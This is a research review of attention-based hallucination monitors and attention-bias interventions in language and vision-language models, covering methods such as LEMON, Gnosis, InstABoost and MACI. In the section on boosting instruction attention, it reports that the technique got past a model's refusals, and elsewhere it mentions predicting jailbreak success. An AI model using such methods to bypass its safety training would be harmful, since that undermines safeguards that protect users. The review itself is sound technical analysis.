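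Xu and colleagues then had the robot stop and look again when entropy stayed above 95 percent of its maximum. On ten simulated tasks, π0.5 succeeded 62.9 percent of the time, compared with 61.6 percent for the best fixed number of movements. With X-VLA, another model from 2025, the rates were 79.0 and 76.1 percent. Real robots succeeded in 37 of 60 trials, compared with 31 for the best fixed number and 33 for the next best adaptive method. The gains are modest, but the method needs no training and adds less than 7 milliseconds to each round of planning.

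### Why the results differ

Head selection can't fully explain the positive results, because only Jeong and colleagues selected heads. Xu and colleagues averaged attention weights over all heads before computing entropy, as Mann and colleagues did, and still found a link with error. Song and colleagues computed entropy for each head before averaging the scores, which avoids making two heads focused on different places look scattered. Their object categories may also have helped, but they didn't test detection without them.

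The task probably matters more. The robot monitors track whether a model is still following its directions, or whether a plan has gone too far beyond the last camera image. Neither study tests whether an answer about an image is right, so their results don't conflict with those of Mann and colleagues.

Song and colleagues did study statements about images, but in a description, every object the model mentions is a claim that the object is there, whereas the answer to a yes-or-no question can also be that it is absent. Suppose attention is focused when an object is present and scattered when it is absent. If a model answers 100 questions about present objects and 100 about absent ones, and gets 85 of each right, focused and scattered maps go with right answers equally often, and the AUROC is 0.5. In a description, scattered attention would mark every hallucination, and the AUROC would be 1.

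Real attention is much less tidy, but some of the errors that Mann and colleagues describe fit this account. In one, when asked whether there was a chair, LLaVA attended only to the chair but answered "No." They found sharp attention on the relevant object in about 15 percent of the wrong answers they examined. They also found scattered attention in about 22 percent of right answers, mostly to questions about the whole scene, such as whether it was a rainy day. These percentages are hard to interpret without knowing how often sharp attention accompanied right answers and scattered attention accompanied wrong ones. But a monitor could look for sharp attention combined with a "No."

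The attention classifiers couldn't use this pattern, because they received the maps without the model's answer. A late hidden state can contain information about both the image and the answer, which may be one reason the hidden-state probe did so much better. Adding the answer to the attention classifiers' input would be an easy way to test this explanation.

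## Performance on new models and against other signals

For most of the detectors described so far, researchers used answers from the same model for training and testing. A developer who switches models has to collect and label new answers before the detector works again. Anyone who can read attention weights can also read token probabilities and hidden states, so an attention monitor is only worth running if it adds something to those signals.

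### Why head numbers do not carry over

A classifier such as Lookback Lens learns one coefficient for each attention head, but the head with the same number in another model may have a different function.

The correlation of 0.04 between heads at the same position in Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B comes from a single word. Bar-Shalom and colleagues looked at both models' descriptions of a restaurant in Santa Barbara. The data record listed different hours for different days and showed the restaurant as closed on Mondays, but both models wrote that it was open from Monday to Sunday. The 0.04 compares the two models' 1,024 lookback ratios at the word "Sunday". The correlation was similarly low across 104 hallucinated words that the two models shared, averaging 0.07 and never exceeding 0.19.

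One remedy is to work out which heads correspond across models. Bar-Shalom and colleagues paired layers by relative depth, then paired the heads in those layers with the most similar average lookback ratios. On models absent from training, this raised the mean AUROC of Lookback Lens from 0.515 to 0.571, which is still poor. Two heads can have the same average and do different things, and the averages for the new model were computed from one response at a time.

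### A network that ignores head order

Their own monitor, LEMON, avoids matching heads altogether. It works as follows.

1. It groups the response into windows of eight tokens and merges the whole prompt into one unit. Attention weights become links between these units, with a separate value for every head in every layer.
2. It applies the same small function to every head. The function combines a window's own values (its attention to itself and the average probability of its tokens) with information from the earlier windows and the prompt, along the links.
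3. A small transformer then passes information along the text, separately for each head but with the same parameters for all of them.
4. LEMON averages the results over all heads and layers and converts the average into a score for each window.

The monitor applies the same function to every head and averages the results, so renumbering the heads can't change its score. Averaging also works for any number of heads, so the same monitor can run on a model with 9 heads per layer or 40.

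Averaging raw attention weights can erase a signal, as with the two heads whose entropies moved in opposite directions. LEMON averages only after the function has processed each head's pattern, so it can treat a head that mostly attends to the preceding words differently from one that mostly attends to the prompt. But it can distinguish heads only by their behaviour in the given text. If two heads behave alike but their behaviour means opposite things, LEMON has to treat them the same, whereas a classifier that identifies heads by number could give them coefficients of opposite sign.

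Ignoring the order of layers is harder to justify, because layers, unlike heads, can't be swapped without changing a model's output. Bar-Shalom and colleagues accept this simplification because it lets the monitor handle models of different depths. They also tested a version that exchanges information between heads and between layers, but it was slightly worse at detecting hallucinations.

LEMON also drops links with weights below 0.1. Since a head's weights add up to 1, at most ten tokens can receive that much from it at once, which keeps the computation small. But the threshold can also remove attention that is spread thinly over a long document. If a head divides 0.9 of its attention evenly over a 100-token source, each token receives only 0.009, so every link to the source is dropped.

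### Results on models absent from training

The main test used six models from 2023 and 2024, with 3 to 13 billion parameters. Bar-Shalom and colleagues trained LEMON on five of them and tested it on the sixth, holding out each model in turn. The task was to find unsupported text in RAGTruth's summaries, answers and business descriptions.

| Monitor | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| LEMON | 0.694 |
| LEMON without token probabilities | 0.656 |
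| Transformer trained on token probabilities alone | 0.645 |
| Token probability, untrained | 0.598 |
| Similar network that depends on head order | 0.587 |
| Lookback Lens with matched heads | 0.571 |
| Lookback Lens | 0.515 |
| Hidden-state probe | 0.514 |

The fifth row is the best evidence that ignoring head order helps. The network in that row had the same inputs and training as LEMON but treated each head according to its position, and it scored 0.107 lower.

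The comparison with token probability is less favourable to attention than it looks, because LEMON is a trained monitor that uses both attention and token probabilities, while the score of 0.598 comes from token probabilities without training. Training a transformer on the same probabilities raised the score to 0.645, so about half of LEMON's advantage may come from training. Attention and token probabilities were about equally useful on their own, and using both added another 0.04 to 0.05.

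The hidden-state result provides almost no evidence about hidden states themselves. Bar-Shalom and colleagues took them from layer 24 of each model, padded the shorter vectors with zeros, and fitted one classifier to all the training models. But the 100th entry of a hidden state in Llama-2 has no particular relation to the 100th entry in Qwen2.5, just as attention heads don't correspond across models, so a score near 0.5 is expected. A fairer comparison would use a detector designed for several models, such as ACT-ViT, which learns from hidden states pooled from multiple models, according to *External Observers May See More Clearly* (2026). Bar-Shalom and other colleagues introduced ACT-ViT in 2025 but didn't include it in this comparison.

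The labels also affect the results. People annotated the responses of the two Llama-2 models and Mistral-7B, while Bar-Shalom and colleagues had Qwen2.5-32B mark the hallucinations for the other three models. In a sample they checked, Qwen often flagged supported statements, such as a mention of a restaurant's free Wi-Fi, which was listed in the record. LEMON's average lead over untrained token probability was 13.7 points on the three models with human labels and 5.4 points on the others. Wrong labels push any score towards 0.5, so the smaller lead may partly reflect Qwen's errors. Those errors can't explain why LEMON led by only 0.9 points (0.685 to 0.676) on Mistral-7B, which had human labels.

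Each of the six models also had a relative among the other five. For example, LEMON had trained on Llama-2-13B when it was tested on Llama-2-7B. A second test covered ten further models with 135 million to 7 billion parameters, including several from families absent from training, such as Pythia and SmolLM2. LEMON's mean AUROC was 0.677, close to its result in the first test. Its lead over token probability grew to 14 points because token probability did worse, at 0.538. LEMON's AUROC on individual models ranged from 0.794 for SmolLM2-1.7B to 0.551 for Phi-4-mini, where token probability was better. These figures are rough, since each rests on only 53 to 100 responses.

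In the second test, the models answered questions from memory. LEMON was trained only on tasks with a source text, but these questions had none, so it could not have detected neglect of a document. It must have used some other pattern that accompanies errors. This makes it useful as a general warning, but it also means a high LEMON score doesn't show that the answer ignored its source.

LEMON's advantage over simpler detectors mostly disappears once labels for the new model are available. Bar-Shalom and colleagues fitted one classifier to LEMON's features and another to ordinary lookback ratios, using the same labelled examples from the new model. The classifier using LEMON's features scored 2.2 points higher with ten examples, but the two did about equally well with more.

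LEMON can also estimate from a prompt alone whether a jailbreak (an attempt to get around a model's safety training) will succeed. Its mean AUROC is 0.650, compared with 0.585 for the best alternative.

### Attention and hidden states in the same model

Attention and hidden states are easier to compare within one model, where the heads and vector entries stay in the same positions. In *Can LLMs Predict Their Own Failures?*, Ghasemabadi and Niu (2025) built a monitor called Gnosis that uses both, and tested each alone. They shrank every attention map to a 256-by-256 grid, then summarised it with a small image-recognition network and a set of fixed statistics. These included entropy and the share of weight near the diagonal, where tokens attend to themselves and their neighbours. The hidden-state part of the monitor used the final layer's hidden states from the whole text.

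The table gives AUROCs for Qwen3-1.7B, a model from 2025. Gnosis was trained on mathematics problems and trivia, so MMLU-Pro, a set of academic questions, tests it on material unlike its training data.

| Input | Competition mathematics | TriviaQA | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed attention statistics | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Attention, with the image-recognition network | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
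| Hidden states | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| Attention and hidden states | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.80 |

On trivia, hidden states clearly outperformed attention, and combining the two did not help. That makes sense if the error is a missing or mistaken fact, because the routing of information between tokens may look the same whether the model writes the right name or the wrong one. On mathematics, attention did as well as hidden states, and combining them helped.

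Response length may explain part of the mathematics result. The weights in each row of an attention map add up to 1, so the average over the whole map is 1 divided by the number of tokens. If the shrinking step averages neighbouring weights, the small grid has the same average, and the monitor can calculate the response's length from it. In the tests of UQAC, wrong solutions to mathematics problems tended to be longer than correct ones. Ghasemabadi and Niu allowed responses of up to 12,000 tokens but didn't compare Gnosis with a monitor based on length alone.

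The hidden-state figures may also be too low because Ghasemabadi and Niu used only the final layer, to save memory. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) tested every layer of three models from 2024 with 7 to 8 billion parameters. On the three benchmarks of natural text, a linear probe did best in the middle layers of Llama and Mistral and somewhat later in Qwen. The method of reading the hidden states also affects the score. On mathematics, Ghasemabadi and Niu's full encoder scored 0.92, while a simple network given the average hidden state scored 0.82.

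Aiersilan's own comparison strongly favours probes on hidden states, with AUROCs of 0.90 to 1.00, against 0.49 to 0.94 for attention entropy. But the probes had an advantage because they were trained on labelled answers, while the entropy was a single untrained number, averaged over the heads of a layer. The models also read answers supplied by the benchmarks, one right and one wrong for each prompt, instead of writing their own, so a probe could learn how the wrong answers tended to be worded.

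Attention entropy was a strong predictor only on HaluEval, where the prompt included the relevant facts. There it scored 0.87 to 0.94, always in the first layer. Aiersilan thinks attention concentrates on the relevant facts when they support the answer. But in the first layer each position still represents its own word, so attention can respond to matching words but hardly to whether a statement follows from the facts. The entropy was also measured at the last token of the answer, so it could have separated right from wrong answers just because they tended to end in different kinds of token, such as a name or a full stop.

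O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues (2025) made a more even comparison in *A Single Direction of Truth*. They gave Gemma-2-9B, a model from 2024, a source text and a continuation. They then fitted one classifier to the model's hidden state at the end of the last sentence, and another of the same type to the lookback ratios of all its heads. On news summaries, the hidden-state classifier had F1 scores of 0.97 and 0.99, 5 to 8 points higher than the lookback-ratio classifier.

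The gap was wider on ContraTales, a set of short stories in which the last sentence may contradict an earlier one, as when a bald man goes for a haircut. Hidden states reached an F1 of 0.75 and lookback ratios 0.48. Measuring how much attention goes back to the story is unlikely to help here, because a contradictory ending may attend to the earlier sentence as much as a consistent one would. But if half of the endings are contradictions, flagging every story would give an F1 of 0.67, so 0.75 isn't impressive either.

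O'Neill and colleagues also traced which parts of Gemma-2-9B raised or lowered the probe's score. Feed-forward networks in layers 7 to 9 had a consistent effect across all three datasets. Attention heads' contributions fluctuated around zero, and the most influential heads differed between datasets. This fits the layer-by-layer arithmetic results described earlier, in which feed-forward networks transform what attention has gathered.

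But hidden-state probes can learn shortcuts as well. When O'Neill and colleagues ran the probe on a million ordinary text passages, the lowest scores went to text that repeated itself. In Gemma-2-2B, pushing the hidden state towards "supported" made 84 percent of summaries repetitive, while 35 percent still contained a hallucination. The probe may partly measure whether a sentence repeats earlier text, which is related to but different from whether that text supports it. Most of the study's hallucinations also came from GPT-4.1 or a similar model told to invent a detail, and these may be easier to recognise than natural ones.

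Hidden states have been less dominant on natural hallucinations. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026) probed the hidden states of Mistral-7B-Instruct while it produced its responses in RAGTruth. A detector that used 33 features computed without access to the model's internals scored 0.770 to 0.833, depending on the classifier. Adding hidden states lowered this to 0.748 to 0.793. The paper concludes that the model doesn't represent that it is hallucinating. A simpler explanation is that the 16,384 additional numbers per token made it easy for the classifier to fit noise. The hidden states also came from four evenly spaced layers, which may not have included the best one.

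Volodichev and colleagues compared small sets of attention and hidden-state features from Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, that read other models' answers. On RAGTruth questions, seven attention features had F1 scores of 0.50 to 0.57, and 64 hidden-state features had 0.56 to 0.57. Hidden states were clearly better on the other two benchmarks, scoring 0.70 to 0.74 on HaluBench, where attention scored 0.62 to 0.64, and 0.63 to 0.67 on TRIVIA+, where attention scored 0.52 to 0.55.

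Hidden states are therefore the better default when labelled answers from the monitored model are available. Attention is more competitive on long reasoning and on RAGTruth, and it sometimes adds information when combined with hidden states. It may also transfer more easily between models. A version of Gnosis trained on Qwen3-1.7B scored an AUROC of 0.93 on mathematics answers from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, compared with 0.96 for a version trained on the larger model itself. Gnosis gives each head a learned label for its position, but removing these labels lowered the attention part's score on mathematics only from 0.92 to 0.90, so that part depended little on head position. Ghasemabadi and Niu caution that Gnosis is not a universal judge, particularly for unrelated models or models that write in a different style.

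### From AUROC to false alarms

To see what an AUROC of 0.80 means for a user, suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 50 wrong, a failure rate of 5 percent. The monitor's scores follow a normal distribution for right answers and another for wrong ones, with equal variance. The distance d between the two averages, in standard deviations, then follows from

$$\text{AUROC}=\Phi\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

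where Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a value. For an AUROC of 0.80, d is 1.19. If the user accepts false alarms on 10 percent of right answers, the threshold must lie 1.28 standard deviations above the average for right answers. The monitor catches the share of failures above that threshold, which is

$$\Phi(d-1.28)=\Phi(-0.09)\approx 0.46$$

It therefore catches 23 of the 50 failures and flags 95 of the 950 correct answers. About one in five flagged answers is wrong. It misses the other 27 failures, so 3 percent of the unflagged answers are wrong, compared with 5 percent of all answers.

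The next table repeats the calculation for other AUROCs. The values 0.60 and 0.69 are close to those of untrained token probability and LEMON on held-out models, and 0.95 is Gnosis's result on mathematics.

| AUROC | Failures caught (of 50) | False alarms (of 950) | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 95 | 5% |
| 0.60 | 9 | 95 | 9% |
| 0.69 | 14 | 95 | 13% |
| 0.80 | 23 | 95 | 20% |
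| 0.95 | 43 | 95 | 31% |

A stricter threshold makes alarms more reliable but misses more failures. A monitor with an AUROC of 0.80 that raises false alarms on 1 percent of correct answers would catch 6 of the 50 failures, and about 40 percent of its alarms would flag real failures.

Monitors often look more precise on benchmarks than they would be in use, because benchmarks contain a much larger share of errors. If half of the 1,000 answers were wrong, the monitor with an AUROC of 0.80 and a 10 percent false-alarm rate would catch about 232 failures and raise 50 false alarms. More than four in five of its alarms would then be right, although its AUROC would be the same. Aiersilan's datasets had this even split, and more than half of the Qwen3-1.7B mathematics answers that Ghasemabadi and Niu scored were wrong.

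Real scores rarely follow two normal distributions. Two monitors with the same AUROC can catch very different shares of failures at a 10 percent false-alarm rate, for example if one identifies a small group of failures with near certainty and ranks the rest at random. Developers should therefore measure the false-alarm rate directly, on data with a realistic share of failures.

Choosing a threshold is difficult on a new model without labels, the situation LEMON is designed for. Its AUROC measures how well it ranks the new model's responses but doesn't provide a threshold. A developer can set one so that the monitor flags, for example, the top 10 percent of unlabelled responses. If failures are rare, most of the flagged responses will be correct, so the false-alarm rate will be a little below 10 percent. But without labels, the developer can't tell how many failures the monitor catches.

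A monitor with many false alarms can still be useful if the next step takes little work. It could select 118 of 1,000 answers for a slower, more accurate check, which would take far less work than checking all of them. It could also stop a response partway. Bar-Shalom and colleagues tried this with Llama-2-13B, one of LEMON's best cases (AUROC 0.851 for answers to questions). When they set the threshold so that users still received 90 percent of the text, the hallucination rate fell by more than 43 percent, but the monitor cut 27 percent of the responses short.

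### Access and cost

Only the company that runs a closed model can monitor its internals, but outsiders can run the finished answer and its source through an open model. Volodichev and colleagues found that classifiers built on a 4-billion-parameter model used this way beat the best of nine language-model judges on two of three benchmarks. However, those judges had only 4 to 9 billion parameters, and far stronger ones are available in 2026.

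Even with an open model, fast attention software doesn't store the attention weights. For a single layer with 32 heads, the full table of weights takes up about 1 gigabyte for 4,000 tokens, and doubling the length of the text quadruples its size. For one 785-token response in a text of about 7,200 tokens, computing statistics from the stored weights added 501 milliseconds and 2.1 gigabytes of memory. Modified software by Volodichev and colleagues added 53 milliseconds and about 0.02 gigabytes. It can't help with monitors that require the weights themselves, such as the topological detector.

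LEMON runs while the model writes, which avoids the worst of this problem. It needs only one new row of attention weights per head for each new token, and it never uses the attention between prompt tokens. On Llama-2-13B, monitoring added 6 percent to decoding time, or 8 percent for the version that exchanges information between heads. The 6 percent version added 2.6 milliseconds per token. LEMON's own network took only 0.3 milliseconds of that, and the rest came from updating the links and switching to slower attention software that exposes the weights. But Bar-Shalom and colleagues measured this on a single example, and the rows get longer as the text grows, so the overhead could differ for long documents.

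Gnosis has a reported latency of 25 milliseconds for responses of up to 12,000 or 24,000 tokens, compared with 930 and 2,465 milliseconds respectively for a separate 8-billion-parameter judge. Gnosis's latency doesn't rise with length, so it evidently excludes the time needed to produce the attention maps, which have 144 million entries per head for 12,000 tokens and 576 million for 24,000.

For long texts, collecting hidden states takes less data than collecting attention weights. In Llama-2-13B, a hidden state has 5,120 entries however long the text is. After 4,000 tokens, the 40 heads of one layer produce 160,000 attention weights for each new token. *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (Klassert, 2026) cites this difference as a reason to use hidden states instead of attention. Its probes predicted whether a program was correct with an AUROC of up to 0.90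 on coding problems, but were less reliable on tasks closer to real software projects.

In models such as Kimi K3, the layers with a fixed-size running memory don't produce comparable attention maps. If such a layer uses linear attention, which adds each token's key and value vectors to the memory, one could estimate how much each token contributed by multiplying each new query with every earlier key. But the results might not be positive or add up to 1, and the software would have to keep all the keys that the design is meant to discard. LEMON could run on the remaining softmax layers, since it accepts any number of layers, but all 16 models in its tests used ordinary softmax attention. A hidden-state probe can still be used on any layer, because every layer produces a hidden state.

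## Changing attention while the model runs

If low attention to a document is correlated with errors, a developer may want to raise that attention, not just monitor it, so that the model makes better use of the document. Some methods change the model's computation at every step without retraining it, whereas guided decoding only chooses among texts that an unmodified model has written. Experiments with these methods are a more direct test than correlations of whether attention weights affect behaviour. The methods also matter for monitoring because many of them raise the same statistic that a monitor would measure.

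### Bias, rescaling and replacement

Papers on "attention intervention" describe several different operations. One is to add a bias, a constant b, to the scores of chosen tokens before the softmax. If those tokens together had a share s of a head's attention, their new share is

$$s'=\frac{s\,e^{b}}{s\,e^{b}+1-s}$$

A bias of 1 raises an attention share of 0.50 to 0.73, but it raises a share of 0.01 only to about 0.03, so a head that put little attention on the tokens still puts most of its attention elsewhere. In the first layer that gets the bias, the value vectors stay the same, so any change in the layer's output comes from the attention weights.

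Rescaling multiplies a head's output by a number. Halving the output, or setting it to zero as in ablation, doesn't change the head's own attention weights, so a context share of 0.6 is still 0.6. Replacement swaps a head's output for the one it produced on a different input. This changes the effects of the attention weights and the value vectors together, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered. Both methods can measure how much a head contributes to an answer, but only the bias directly tests the attention weights.

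### More attention to function words

The main negative result comes from Dangal and Shakya, who in July 2026 tested biasing attention toward articles, prepositions and punctuation marks. They applied bias strengths of 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 2 to every head of four models from 2019 to 2024, with 124 million to 3.2 billion parameters. In OPT-1.3B, the effect ranged from a gain of 2.8 percentage points at a distance of 15 tokens to a loss of 1.5 points at 40 tokens. With so many distances and strengths tested, a few differences of this kind could arise by chance.

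The apparent harm in LLaMA-3.2-3B, of up to 5.0 points, appeared with a bias of 0.1, which changes the ratio between weights by only about 10 percent. Both LLaMA models had just two runs, so noise could plausibly explain the harm, and the null result for the 1B model is weak evidence. It is also unclear what the points measure, because Dangal and Shakya report changes in "degradation" without defining it for this experiment, and they use the word both for attention that falls with distance and for worse predictions.

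The 16 to 24 percent rise in attention is oddly small. A bias of 2 would raise a function word's weight in a single head by so little only if function words already had about four-fifths of the attention. The starting value for OPT-1.3B, 0.0113, is also the average for all tokens at that distance in another of their experiments. The figures may therefore mix function words with other tokens, whose weights fell. If so, attention to function words rose more than reported, which would make the lack of benefit at short distances more convincing.

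Dangal and Shakya also compare models to argue that attention merely describes what a model does. The models read four made-up facts about people with rare names, then had to rank the right name above the other three. Random guessing would succeed 25 percent of the time.

| Model | Attention lost between 5 and 80 tokens | Right name ranked first at 80 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 91.8% | 10.0% |
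| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 89.7% | 58.5% |
| OPT-1.3B | 81.7% | 84.0% |

The difference between LLaMA and OPT is what falling attention would predict, though the paper describes it as the opposite, because the model whose attention decays faster also retrieves worse. Three models are too few to settle the matter, especially since GPT-2 has a tenth of the parameters of the others. A better argument against the prediction is that accuracy in OPT-1.3B rose from 36 to 84 percent as the fact moved from 10 to 80 tokens away, even though attention fell over that distance. But moving the fact also changed the spacing between the facts, which may have made them easier to tell apart.

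Dangal and Shakya prefer the explanation that function words help through the information in their hidden states, regardless of how much attention they get. This is plausible, and it would explain why biasing attention toward them achieves so little, since a bias can help only if the chosen tokens hold useful information that the model underuses.

### More attention to instructions

An instruction is a better candidate. Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models*, present InstABoost, which adds the same bias to every instruction token in all heads and layers. They tested it mainly on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a 2024 model. The table shows the share of outputs that met each task's goal.

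| Type of task | Instruction alone | Instruction with bias |
|---|---|---|
| Adopting a persona | 0.860 | 0.925 |
| Expressing an emotion | 0.693 | 0.880 |
| Getting past the model's refusals | 0.000 | 0.594 |
| Answering questions | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| Toxicity | 0.640 | 0.620 |

The margins of error are mostly between 0.03 and 0.10, so the gain is clear for emotions but less so for personas. Guardieiro and colleagues used separate validation examples to choose the bias from a range of 0 to 3, and required the text to stay reasonably fluent. Their claim that the method never harms performance is nearly right, since the drop on toxicity is well within the margin of error.

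The large gain on refusals is poor evidence that attention to the instruction made the difference. A baseline labelled "random", which alters hidden states, got past the refusals 82.5 percent of the time, so disturbing the model seems to be enough. A useful control would be to boost attention to an equally long stretch of unrelated text.

Guardieiro and colleagues explain the effect with a simplified model in which the instruction and the rest of the prompt supply competing rules. If m instruction rules and k other rules apply at some step, the other text has to be stronger by a factor of

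$$\frac{m\,e^{b}+k}{m+k}$$

to override the instruction. With one instruction rule, four others and a bias that multiplies weights by 5, the factor is 9/5, or 1.8. But each of the other rules also loses influence by the same factor, and some of them come from the user's question. Too strong a bias should therefore produce a model that follows the instruction and forgets the question.

SpotLight, an older method that raises attention to the instruction toward a fixed minimum share, can make a model neglect the question. At a high setting, a model told to sound sad and asked "How do you define art?" described its sadness and did not discuss art. In the same test, answers with InstABoost stayed relevant at its highest settings, though they became somewhat less fluent.

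### More attention to documents and images

*COMPASS* (Sahay, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) links a monitor and an attention bias in a feedback loop. At each token, a classifier estimates the risk of hallucination from recent context shares in every head. If the risk is above a threshold, a controller similar to a thermostat adds a bias to the source tokens in 16 heads of each layer in the upper half of the model. Sahay and colleagues set the threshold on development data and capped the controller's output at 1, but they don't explain how they chose the other settings.

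The classifier's AUROC was between 0.79 and 0.95 on four models from 2023 and 2024, with 7 to 13 billion parameters. With the bias, hallucination rates fell by 2.8 to 5.8 percentage points. Sahay and colleagues don't report the starting rates, margins of error or answer lengths. They list a control that boosts random heads but give no results for it.

The size of the bias is also uncertain. In the published algorithm, the heads in a layer divide the controller's output among them, so the average bias is at most 1/16. That would raise a context share of 0.50 only to 0.52, and such a small change seems unlikely to prevent many hallucinations. Elsewhere the paper describes each head as getting the full output, which could raise the share to 0.73.

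The models copied more from the source, with the share of words in matching phrases rising by 0.04 to 0.12. This may reflect better grounding. But copying lowers one of the paper's measures, the number of unsupported phrases, even when the copied words are irrelevant, because that measure excludes any phrase with a short word-for-word match in the source.

Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) report a cleaner positive result, for images, in *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive*. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing a task, to train Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a model from 2025, to play two grid games and a card game and to find objects in simulated rooms. Its accuracy on simple questions about single screenshots also rose by up to about 11 percentage points, and its later layers attended somewhat more to the image. They then returned to the original model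 and tried to produce the same improvement with a fixed bias in the upper half of its layers. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Tokens with the bias | Counting holes | Reading a card | Counting boxes | Naming an object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.9 | 82.2 | 25.0 | 78.8 |
| Image | 33.9 | 83.3 | 27.9 | 80.5 |
| Text | 23.3 | 77.8 | 24.3 | 78.8 |
| Image and text | 30.6 | 81.7 | 26.4 | 78.9 |
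| Image, lower layers instead | 31.7 | 81.7 | 26.4 | 79.0 |

Each answer is just a number or a name, so the model couldn't gain by writing less. In the controls, boosting attention to the text lowered accuracy on three of the four tasks, which also supports the idea that it matters which tokens get the attention.

However, the gains are small in absolute terms. The first three test sets have 180, 180 and 140 images, so the bias added 9, 2 and 4 right answers. The percentages for naming objects fit only the full set of 800 images, not the 160 set aside for testing, so the gain there is 14 answers out of 800. Zhang and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation to pick the bias from nine values between 0 and 5. They don't say whether they tuned the controls separately, and they give no margins of error. A version with a trained bias raised accuracy by 0.6 to 11.1 points on three other models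 with 4 to 7 billion parameters, but it needed labelled questions.

Attention probably doesn't account for much of what reinforcement learning achieved. During that training, the average attention per image token rose only from 0.340 to 0.358 of the average over all tokens. When Zhang and colleagues trained the bias for counting boxes, the same ratio rose from 0.411 to 0.632. The bias thus shifted attention much more than reinforcement learning did, but produced gains of similar or smaller size. The fixed bias also added 3.9 to 7.8 points on hole counting when they applied it to models already trained with reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning had worked mainly by correcting attention, the bias should have added less.

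### Heads that drive or resist hallucination

A uniform bias treats all heads alike, although some may be pushing the model toward the error. *Causal Evidence for Attention Head Imbalance in Modality Conflict Hallucination* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses path patching to look for such heads in five vision-language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The models were given questions with a false premise, for example about an object that isn't in the picture.

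1. The model gets the picture with the misleading question. The researchers measure how much it prefers the false answer to the true one, as a difference in log probability.
2. The model gets the same picture with a neutral question, and the researchers save the output of every head.
3. They repeat the misleading run with one head's output replaced by the saved one, and measure the preference again.

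If the preference for the false answer drops from 2.0 to 1.5, the head was driving the hallucination, with a score of 0.5. If the preference rises, the head was resisting it. Jiang and colleagues averaged these scores over 256 examples. In all five models, the driving heads were more numerous and more spread out than the resisting heads, and they had more total influence (1.5 times as much on average). The five strongest resisting heads accounted for 27 percent of all resistance, compared with 14 percent of the drive for the five strongest driving heads.

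The scores still predicted the heads' effects when the models wrote their own answers. Setting the driving heads to zero lowered the hallucination rate by 5 to 26 percentage points, and setting the resisting heads to zero raised it. Removing the same number of random heads had little effect on the rate. The driving heads cluster in the middle and later layers, where removing any head might have more effect, so random heads from those same layers would be a stronger control.

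Zeroing heads also worsens answers to ordinary questions, so Jiang and colleagues built MACI, which zeroes them only when a probe on the resisting heads detects a false premise. The rates are in percent.

| Model | Hallucinations | With MACI | Accuracy on neutral questions | With MACI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 28.8 | 24.1 | 78.2 | 77.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 30.5 | 26.4 | 74.7 | 74.6 |
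| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 44.4 | 26.2 | 71.9 | 70.0 |
| InternVL3-8B | 69.0 | 46.8 | 73.5 | 68.8 |
| LLaVA-7B | 86.4 | 67.6 | 63.4 | 56.9 |

This is good evidence that particular heads contribute to hallucination, but it isn't evidence about their attention weights. The two questions contain different words, so a head that contributes to hallucination could have identical weights in both runs and pass on different value vectors. A monitor that read only the weights would then detect no difference. Jiang and colleagues also tested ASCD, a method that chooses heads by their attention statistics. Hallucinations rose slightly in four of the five models, and accuracy on neutral questions fell in all five. They suspect that the statistics don't separate heads specific to hallucination from heads the model needs for everything else.

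### Shorter captions can look more accurate

Many attempts to reduce hallucination by changing attention use image captions and a benchmark called CHAIR, which compares the objects in a caption with those known to be in the picture. It measures the share of captions with at least one false object and the share of all object mentions that are false.

A model can improve the first figure just by writing less. If each mention has a 5 percent chance of being false, a caption with ten objects has a 40 percent chance of containing an error and one with five has a 23 percent chance, though the expected share of false mentions is 5 percent in both. If early mentions are false 2 percent of the time and later ones 8 percent, stopping halfway also lowers that share, from 5 to 2 percent. Song and colleagues' results are an extreme case, because stronger intervention mostly made the model name fewer things.

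Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) report the same problem in *Beyond Visual Enhancement*. They move each head's query toward the average key of the image tokens instead of adding a bias. This usually raises those tokens' scores. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a strong fixed shift lowered the share of captions with a false object from 56.0 to 39.0 percent. But it also cut the average caption from 404 to 200 tokens, and the share of object mentions that were false fell only from 10.0 to 9.3 percent. Most of the apparent improvement therefore seems to come from shorter captions. A shift that varied with the model's own query did better, with false objects in 40.2 percent of captions, 8.3 percent of object mentions false, and an average of 292 tokens per caption.

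Checking caption length alone is not enough. When Ma and colleagues applied their full method to Qwen3.5-9B, captions grew from 224 to 250 tokens, but the share of real objects mentioned fell from 74.1 to 67.1 percent.

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Causally-Grounded Dual-Path Attention Intervention for Object Hallucination Mitigation in LVLMs*, found that raising attention to the image reduces hallucination and shortens the text, while raising attention to the text does the opposite. Their method, Owl, contrasts predictions from both settings. On LLaVA-1.5, a model from 2023, Owl lowered the share of captions with a false object from 47.4 to 26.2 percent and shortened captions from 109 to 98 words or tokens. An earlier method that boosts image attention reached 31.8 percent and shortened captions more, to 85. These figures are the best of 20 runs.

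In *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA*, Sandhu, Senapati and Kammachi (2026) started with heads in LLaVA-1.5-7B whose attention to the image dropped around false object words, and kept the 32 whose ablation most changed the probability of those words. They then retrained only these heads on pairs of good and bad captions, with a penalty on object words whenever the heads' attention to the image was low. The share of captions with a false object fell from 37.0 to 23.0 percent. Sandhu and colleagues stress that average caption length also fell, from 61.1 to 29.6 words, and the share of real objects mentioned fell from 78 to 70 percent.

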